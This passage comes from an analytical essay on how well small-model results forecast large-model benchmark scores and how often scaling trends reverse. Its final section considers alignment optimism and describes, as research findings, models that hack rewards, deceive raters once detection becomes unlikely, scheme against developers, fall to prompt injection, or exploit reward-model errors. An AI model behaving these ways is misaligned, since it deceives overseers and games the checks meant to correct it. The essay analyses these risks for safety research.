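| Everything from the largest PaLM | 27.1 | 15% |

The 95% figure, which people are most likely to quote, mainly measures how well the network fills gaps between results it was trained on. If the hidden result came from a prompt with two solved examples, the training data often included the same model's result on the same task with one or three examples.

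The last two rows test extrapolation to a larger model. The PaLM row is the stricter test because no other model in the data was as large as PaLM 540B, while the GPT-3 forecast could use results from Gopher, a family that extends to 280 billion parameters. The PaLM forecast explained 15% of the variance, which is hardly better than giving every task the model's average score. PaLM 540B was also the first model to beat chance on 25 of the tasks that Jason Wei lists as emergent, so smaller models' scores gave little indication of those gains.

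Part of the 27-point error comes from the method. When Ye and colleagues used a tenth of the PaLM 540B results to choose the network's settings, without training on them, the error on the rest fell to 19 points. In other tests with unfamiliar combinations of model family and task, the network often predicted scores that were too high, including sudden jumps that never happened.

### A ladder of small models

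A more controlled approach is to train small models with the same architecture and training text as the large one. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, trained 16 such models, with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and used them to predict the task performance of two OLMo 2 models. The 7-billion-parameter model took about 80 times as much compute as the largest of the 16 small models, and the 13-billion-parameter model took about 200 times as much.

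The forecast has two steps. The first predicts the loss on a task's correct answers from the number of parameters and training tokens, using the same kind of formula as for pretraining loss. The second turns that loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve. All the questions were in the cloze format. The errors, in percentage points, were:

| Task | 7B model | 13B model |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.6 | 0.3 |
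| PIQA (physical common sense) | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Social IQa | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 10.4 | 11.1 |
| Average | 3.8 | 4.2 |

The two ARC tasks account for about 60% of the total error. Without them, the average error would be 2.0 points for both models. The larger models did better on both tasks than the trend predicted, so these errors aren't reversals, though they are a serious problem for anyone planning a training run.

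Replacing the task's own loss with loss on C4, a general collection of web text, cut the ARC-Challenge errors to 0.9 and 2.5 points but raised the HellaSwag errors to 3.7 and 4.7. A developer would have to choose between the two methods before seeing the large model's scores.

Bhagia and colleagues left BoolQ and Winogrande out of their main results because their scores were too noisy. They found that noise could partly predict bad forecasts, since tasks whose loss varied more across the last ten checkpoints of a small model tended to have larger errors when the second step converted loss into accuracy (a correlation of 0.82 for the 7B model).

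The ladder also fails when models answer by letter, because the small models score near chance. To forecast MMLU in that format, the researchers needed checkpoints from the large models, taken up to halfway through the 7B run and a quarter of the way through the 13B run. The forecasts were then off by only 0.3 and 0.4 points, but a developer would already have done much of the training.

### A law with two parameters

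*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, by researchers at Apple, skips the intermediate loss and predicts accuracy directly from training compute C:

−log Q = A/C^α

Here Q is accuracy, rescaled for multiple-choice tasks so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1. The constants A and α are positive, and the researchers fit them separately for each benchmark. If Q is 0.40 and α is 0.3, using 6.7 times the compute divides −log Q by 6.7^0.3, or about 1.77, which raises Q to 0.60. On a test with four options, accuracy rises from 55% to 70%.

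The law applies at a fixed ratio of training tokens to parameters, which was 20 in the main experiments. The researchers fitted it to models trained with up to 6 × 10^21 FLOPs and tested it on models trained with up to 6.7 times that compute, the largest of which had 17 billion parameters. Across 12 benchmarks, the average error was 2.0 points. The largest errors were 5.6 points on GSM8K and 3.0 on HellaSwag. Relative to the actual score, the worst forecast was for LBPP, a set of programming problems, where scores were so low that an error of 1.5 points amounted to 13.4%.

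A more flexible formula, which lets the slope change once, had an average error of 2.5 points. Each formula was more accurate on six of the 12 benchmarks, but the simpler one had a lower average error because its worst misses were smaller. On GSM8K, the flexible formula was off by 8.1 points.

The Apple researchers found that direct prediction beat the two-step method, while Bhagia and colleagues found the opposite, with average errors above 30 points when they predicted accuracy in one step. These results conflict less than they appear to, because the two one-step formulas were tested under different conditions. Bhagia and colleagues' formula had seven free parameters, fitted to 16 models with varying ratios of tokens to parameters. The Apple law has two parameters and a fixed ratio, and it was extrapolated over a much shorter range. Nobody has tested it at 80 or 200 times the compute, so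 its smaller error doesn't show that it is the better method for a long extrapolation.

The law also works only on tasks where models have already begun to improve. The researchers fitted it only to models that scored at least 5 points above chance, and found that forecasts became reliable only beyond some level of compute, which differed between tasks. The training text matters too. When they trained models on C4 alone, performance on mathematics and programming stayed at chance, and only 8 of the 12 benchmarks rose more than 10 points above it.

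### Forecasting the rest of a training run

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* replaces the formula with a neural network that learned what accuracy curves look like from 144 training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters. The network predicts a new model's accuracy over the last 80% of training from the model's accuracy over the first 20% and the probabilities it gives to individual tokens of ordinary text.

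On 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves, which predict accuracy from loss. The logistic curves had an advantage because the researchers gave them the true future loss. Among the ten benchmarks with separate results, the network's error was largest on BoolQ (5.3 points) and smallest on HellaSwag (0.5). On BoolQ, the logistic curves were off by 6.5 points, compared with 7.0 for always guessing the average accuracy from past runs.

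Most of this test measures how well the network predicts a model's scores later in training from its own early scores, not how well it predicts larger models. Some of the test models were larger than any in the training data, up to Pythia's 12 billion parameters, but the network was still given scores from the first fifth of each run. Someone deciding whether to build a model ten times larger has no such scores.

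The fitted logistic curves and a more flexible formula had errors about four times as large on Pythia and OLMo-Hybrid as on new runs of familiar models. These two families differ from the models used to fit the formulas in training text, size and architecture. A formula that fits one family well may therefore predict another poorly, even when the forecaster knows the new model's exact loss.

### Averages and worst cases

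Errors in opposite directions cancel in an average over many tasks, as Gadre and colleagues' results showed, but how much they cancel depends on whether the tasks tend to miss together. If the forecasts for n tasks each have a typical error of σ, and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of the average is

σ · √(1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ)

If the typical error on each of 16 tasks is 4 points, the typical error of their average is 1.0 point when the errors are unrelated and 2.3 points when their correlation is 0.3. With 100 tasks and the same correlation, it is still 2.2 points, because adding tasks reduces the effect of errors specific to each task but not of errors they share.

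Forecast errors are likely to be shared when several tasks depend on the same skill. In Bhagia and colleagues' 7B model, accuracy on questions with lettered answer options rose rapidly on every task at around 70,000 training steps. A forecast that put this rise too late would have been too low on every task, so averaging across tasks wouldn't have reduced the error much.

A smooth trend within a task can also hide declines, because the task's score is an average over questions. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* recounts that OpenAI forecast GPT-4's performance on HumanEval from models with a thousandth of the compute. OpenAI also noted that performance on individual problems could fall with scale despite the smooth overall trend.

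The error of a predicted average is different from the average error over single tasks, which is what the ladder, the two-parameter law and the neural network report. These averages ignore the direction of each miss, so nothing cancels, but many small errors can still hide a few large ones:

| Test | What it predicts | Average error (points) | Worst reported task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhagia and colleagues, 7B | About 80 times the compute | 3.8 | ARC-Challenge, 10.4 |
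| Bhagia and colleagues, 13B | About 200 times the compute | 4.2 | ARC-Challenge, 11.1 |
| *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* | Up to 6.7 times the compute | 2.0 | GSM8K, 5.6 |
| *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* | The last 80% of a training run | 2.0 | BoolQ, 5.3 |

In each row, the worst error is between 2.6 and 2.8 times the average. These ratios are probably similar by coincidence, and a suite with more tasks would usually have a larger worst error. But someone who cares about one task should allow for an error well above the published average.

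### What remains unreliable

Training methods change, so a trend fitted to last year's models may not hold for this year's. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this on thousands of models trained further after pretraining. For each level of pretraining compute, they estimated a ceiling that 98% of models should not exceed. They then checked how many models from the next period stayed below it.

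On four of six benchmarks, the share of models at or below the ceiling was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. That is a loose match, since an error of 2 points could double the share of models above the ceiling from 2% to 4%. On hard mathematics problems the ceiling kept rising, so a forecast from older models was too low. Zhang and colleagues compared models only within the range of compute that both periods covered, so their results test whether a trend lasts over time, but not whether it extends to larger models.

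Even pretraining loss, the smoothest of these quantities, is hard to extrapolate from very small models. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues fitted its trend on models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it at 268 million. Lowering the learning rate towards the end of training, a common practice, reduced the squared error of the forecast by 98%. They still warn that extrapolation compounds small errors and that forecasting task scores adds more. They cite the finding that only 39% of tasks scale predictably.

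Small models are also the hardest to train well. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of the training settings tested came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. If a developer tunes every size equally lightly, the smallest models will tend to end up furthest from their best loss. The trend would then look steeper than it is, and the forecast for a large model would be too optimistic.

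The main formulas in these tests (the ladder's curves, the two-parameter law and Zhang and colleagues' ceilings) can only rise or level off as compute grows, so if performance declined, their forecasts would be too high. Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, propose a formula that can change direction, and report considerably more accurate extrapolations than with earlier formulas. They designed it to change direction mainly to account for overfitting and for settings such as the learning rate, where too much of something makes a model worse.

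Such a formula still needs some sign of where the turn is, and the first few points of a U-shaped curve may show only a decline.

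## Whether rare reversals justify optimistic extrapolation

If a benchmark score has risen at every model size so far, it will probably rise at the next size too. The best available estimate of the chance of a fall is about 5%, and most of the falls counted in that estimate were tiny. But the estimate comes from ordinary benchmarks and covers a single step up in size, so it is much weaker evidence about properties such as honesty, or about models several sizes larger.

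The case for optimism has three premises:

1. Few tasks get worse as models get larger.
2. The property we care about behaves like a typical benchmark task.
3. What holds at the sizes tested so far also holds at larger sizes.

If all three premises are true, a property that has improved so far will probably keep improving. This argument is a reconstruction, since writers who argue from favourable trends usually cite the trend rather than a reversal rate, and tend to leave the last two premises unstated.

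### Arguments from smooth trends and warnings of sudden change

Garriga-Alonso, in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, makes a strong version of the optimistic case, though he says he isn't fully convinced of it. He argues that models have become better at following their developers' intentions, even as developers have put them under increasing pressure to score well in training. The classic account of AI risk predicted that this pressure would give models goals that people don't share. Reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating, is rarer than he expected and seems to decline with each release.

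The obvious objection is that models may behave well only because they are too weak to gain from behaving badly. Garriga-Alonso replies that they are also too weak to hide their plans when they write out their reasoning, and that nobody has seen them plan a takeover in that reasoning. He sees no reason for such plans to appear suddenly, and he expects each well-behaved model to help supervise the next.

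This last point makes the argument considerably stronger, because the trend then has to hold only from one model to the next. Developers can recover from a reversal if they test each new model and fix what got worse, but they have to notice it first. *On the Limits of Scale* points out that Qwen's own technical report shows accuracy on a counting benchmark falling from 88.4% to 84.9% to 80.5% as the model grows from 2 to 8 billion parameters, a decline the report does not discuss. The reply about visible reasoning also depends on a trend, since larger models may get better at hiding their plans.

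Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) argue in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that smooth improvement in general performance does not make particular abilities predictable. They compare this to weather forecasting, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than single days. GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition was below 1% in models with fewer than 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. A harmful ability could appear in the same way, so studying small models might not reveal it. Some abilities also stay unknown until somebody tries the right input, so until then researchers have no scaling curve to extrapolate for them.

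Steinhardt (2023), in *Emergent Deception and Emergent Optimization*, describes a way in which good behaviour could give way quickly. Suppose that people rate a model's answers from 1 to 7 during training. A good honest answer gets 6, a deceptive answer gets 6.5 if nobody catches it, and a deceptive answer gets 1 if somebody does. If the model escapes detection with probability p, deception pays when

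6.5p + 1(1 − p) > 6

which requires p to be above 91%. A model that would succeed 90% of the time never tries, and one that would succeed 92% of the time always does.

Steinhardt adds that the change would be less abrupt in practice, because deception is easier on some questions than on others. An invented example shows how much smoothing this provides. Suppose the chance of escaping detection varies between questions with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points:

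| Average chance of escaping detection | Questions on which deception pays |
|---|---|
| 70% | Below 0.01% |
| 80% | 1.5% |
| 90% | 43% |

The underlying skill improves by 10 points at each step, but scores on a test of honesty would be about 100%, 98.5% and 57%. Someone who had only the first two scores would have little reason to expect such a large drop in the third.

Steinhardt proposes forecasting by looking for abilities that would reduce training loss but don't exist yet, and for complex strategies that could start to beat simple ones as models improve. Step-by-step reasoning is one such strategy, since it hurts small models and helps large ones. Because his warning is about particular properties for which he can describe a mechanism, it is harder to answer with an average over benchmark tasks.

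### How often a rising curve falls at the next size

Curves that rise and then fall would mislead an optimist, but the BIG-bench classification had no class for them. The 2.4% of BIG-bench tasks that get worse with scale is the wrong figure for the first premise, because the overall trend on those five tasks was already unfavourable and nobody would have cited it as grounds for optimism. Hakim cites a higher count for BIG-bench, 12 tasks out of 204, which has the same limitation because it is also a share of all tasks.

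The useful figure is a conditional reversal rate:

rate = (first falls after an unbroken rise) / (all steps that follow an unbroken rise)

For example, InternVL's accuracy on MME, a set of yes/no questions about images, was 77.7, 79.2, 84.0, 88.3, 85.9 and 88.7% at six sizes. The first step doesn't count because it only establishes that the curve is rising. The next three steps count, and the last of these is a fall, from 88.3 to 85.9%. The final step doesn't count because that fall ended the rise.

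No study seems to report this rate, but we can calculate it from the overall accuracies in *On the Limits of Scale*. The table covers nine sets of questions. It leaves out the mixture-of-experts models, whose effective size is unclear, and Molmo, which has only two sizes.

| Family | Sizes | Steps after an unbroken rise | Falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 4 | 17 | 1 |
| InternVL3.5 | 6 | 33 | 2 |
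| Gemma 3 | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| Total | | 59 | 3 |

Scores fell in 3 of 59 steps to a larger model, or 5.1%. The falls were 0.1, 0.5 and 2.4 points, and in each case a larger model later passed the previous peak. Only the 2.4-point fall, on MME, is clearly larger than sampling error. Counting that one alone gives a rate of 1.7%. Including the mixture-of-experts models, ordered by total parameters, gives 6 falls in 84 steps, or 7.1%.

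Even if the steps were independent, 3 in 59 would be compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 14%. Noise also raises the observed rate, because a curve is more likely to have risen without a break if its latest score was high by chance, and the next score is then less likely to exceed it.

The rate of reversals is probably higher for narrower tasks. *On the Limits of Scale* found a rate of 5.9% for subtasks between neighbouring model sizes, but that figure combines curves that had been rising up to that point with curves that hadn't.

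Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, come closest to testing whether performance on single questions falls by more than noise explains. They asked six Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, each question 20 times. For each question, they fitted the best curve that never falls as model size increases, then tested whether the answers departed from it by more than chance would explain. For instance, if one model answers correctly 16 times and the next larger model 10 times, the best such curve gives both models 13 correct answers.

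The test is designed to flag at most 5% of questions by mistake. It flagged 8% of the mathematics problems in MATH and 9% of those in GSM8K, 32% of questions in MMLU, and 56% of the difficult science questions in GPQA. So falls on single questions are common on some benchmarks, even after allowing for variation between repeated answers. The test flags a fall anywhere on the curve, so these aren't conditional rates. Hu and colleagues also ordered the models by their score on each benchmark instead of by size, and had only one trained model at each size.

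A conditional rate applies to a single step up in model size. If it stays at 5.1% and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one fall over the next three sizes is 1 − 0.949³, or about 14.5%. Even if falls are rare at each step, calling them "rare" can therefore be misleading when extrapolating over several sizes.

### Whether the property resembles a benchmark task

The rate of reversals across a whole suite can be badly wrong for one class of tasks, as it is for the bias and toxicity tasks in BIG-bench. Among the examples of other social risks that Wei and colleagues summarise, scale reduced gender bias about occupations but increased memorisation of training text, and the trend on truthfulness differed between GPT-3 and Gopher. These examples are closer to what people worry about than a list of exam subjects is, although they aren't a random sample of properties.

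Even Garriga-Alonso's evidence doesn't show every property improving with scale. He cites research on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules). Without explicit safety training, larger models weren't consistently more resistant to them.

When there are no comparable tasks, we have only the property's own record. Laplace's rule of succession gives the chance that the next step is favourable after m favourable steps in a row as

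(m + 1)/(m + 2)

if every underlying rate was equally plausible beforehand. After four good steps, the chance of a fall at the next is 1 in 6, or 17%. Using 5% instead means assuming that the property belongs with the benchmark tasks, and for honesty or resistance to attack that assumption needs its own defence.

The comparison fails in a different way when the property is the absence of a dangerous ability. An emergent curve is good news for an ordinary skill, but here it means that a larger model has gained a dangerous ability that smaller models lacked. The relevant rate is therefore how often an ability that no model has shown appears in a larger one. Of the 87 BIG-bench tasks that were flat before PaLM, PaLM beat chance on 42, or 48%. That is twenty times the 2.4% that an optimist might have quoted, although PaLM differs from the earlier models in more than scale and most of these tasks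 are harmless.

A score may also stop measuring the property it is meant to measure, and keep rising while that property gets worse. Barak (2026), in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, reports that more capable models have so far been better aligned (closer to what their developers intend) on several measures. He considers it especially good news that models show little sign of scheming, or secretly working against their developers, and sees reason to hope that this will last. But he warns that if models did start scheming, even measuring their alignment would be hard, because they can often tell what situation they are in.

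Optimists can fairly reply to some of this that many recorded reversals are small, confined to part of the size range, or removable by a better prompt. In *On the Limits of Scale*, the smallest model clearly beat the largest in only 9 of 666 comparisons. McKenzie and colleagues found that adding solved examples to the prompt improved the trend on most of the prize-winning tasks they tested. Someone who uses a model for ordinary work can check a few prompts, or go back to the smaller model, and will rarely lose much.

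Better prompting doesn't always help, even on ordinary tasks. Solved examples didn't remove the inverse trend on Redefine for the Gopher models, and on Sig Figs they made every model tested worse. Better prompting is even less reassuring for security. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in text that the model is supposed to treat as data. Because the attacker chooses that text, it is little comfort that the trend improves when a careful user writes the whole prompt. McKenzie and colleagues single out this kind of task as one where performance is likely to keep getting worse with scale, because models don't learn to separate instructions from other text. They add that marking the two differently during training could reduce the problem.

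They also describe a more general way for a good trend to turn bad. Developers often train a model against a stand-in for what they want, such as a program that predicts which answers people will prefer. As the model scores higher with that program, its answers first improve and then get worse, because it starts to exploit the program's mistakes. Answer quality therefore follows an inverted U, and the rising half looks the same as a trend that will keep improving.

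### Sizes that nobody has tested

A count with no reversals at all would still leave some room for them. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent tasks is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest rate that gives this at least a 5% chance is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

By the "rule of three", if there are no reversals in 60 independent tasks, the true rate could still be as high as 5% (at 95% confidence). Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 tasks with no reversals.

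Tasks run on the same models aren't independent. One badly trained large model can lower many scores at once, and one new skill can raise many. A common approximation replaces n with an effective number of tasks,

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between reversals on different tasks. With 60 tasks and a correlation of only 0.05, the effective number is about 15, and the limit rises from 5% to about 18%. In the extreme case, where a whole family turns or doesn't, only the number of families matters. Four families without a reversal would leave room for a rate of 53%.

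Testing models on more tasks makes us surer about the sizes already tested, but it can't show what happens at an untested size. For example, the five Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 32 billion parameters scored within 9 points of one another on 100 questions about driving. The 235-billion model scored 16 points below the 32-billion model and 19 below the smallest. On 18 questions, exactly one of the two largest models was right, and on 17 of those it was the 32-billion model, which is very unlikely to be chance.

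The reversal may not be due to scale alone, because the largest model is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 22 billion parameters per token, fewer than the 32-billion-parameter model uses. But developers change designs as they build larger models, so a forecast for the next release has to allow for design changes as well as size.

It is also difficult for researchers outside the companies to study untested sizes. The makers of the strongest models of 2026 rarely publish parameter counts, and *On the Limits of Scale* excluded closed models for this reason. Recent counts of reversals are therefore based on model families with public weights. Applying them to the leading models means extrapolating across developers and training methods, usually without knowing the difference in size.

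A trend that continues as models get larger should still change our minds somewhat. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, for example, Hubinger says he used to put a 5–10% probability on the danger that training a model purely to predict text would produce an agent with its own goals. Models have since become much larger without this happening, and he has lowered his estimate to 1–5%. Using the midpoints, the odds fell by a factor of about 2.6. He still allows that the pattern could break at some point. He also never thought this danger was most of the difficulty, and good news about it needn't lower the estimates for other dangers.

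### Many properties, unequal costs

Someone who wants every important property to keep improving needs much more than a low rate for each. If each of k independent properties reverses with probability p, the chance of at least one reversal is

1 − (1 − p)^k

| Rate per property | 10 properties | 50 properties | 100 properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (BIG-bench without bias and toxicity tasks) | 5% | 22% | 39% |
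| 2.4% (all of BIG-bench) | 22% | 70% | 91% |
| 5.1% (next step after an unbroken rise) | 41% | 93% | 99% |

At a reversal rate of 2.4%, there is a 70% chance that at least one of 50 properties gets worse. The expected number of reversals is only 1.2, so an observer could still truthfully report that almost everything had improved.

Correlation between the properties usually lowers the chance of at least one reversal without changing the expected number. If all 50 always moved together, the chance would be 2.4%, but a reversal would make every property worse at once. This is more dangerous for someone who can tolerate a few isolated failures but not a general one.

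A count of reversals weights them equally, although some do far more harm than others. Suppose a reversal on any of 49 properties does 1 unit of harm and a reversal on the 50th does 1,000. If each has a 2.4% chance of reversing, the 49 together contribute about 1.2 units of expected harm and the 50th contributes 24, or 95% of the total. The decision then depends almost entirely on the rate for that one property rather than the average over all 50, and that property may belong to a class that the benchmarks barely cover.

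Rare reversals could in principle justify optimism if they only affected properties where failure does little harm. The prize-winning inverse scaling tasks are some evidence for this, since McKenzie and colleagues found no strong demonstration that failing them would cause serious harm in the real world. But people did not yet trust the models in the contest with much, and the harm from a failure depends on what the model is doing when it fails.

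Barak isn't reassured by the favourable trend he describes, because he thinks alignment is improving too slowly to match the higher stakes that come with more capable models. If a larger model fails half as often as its predecessor but each failure does three times the damage, the expected harm from the same number of uses rises by 50%, even though the scaling curve shows no reversal.
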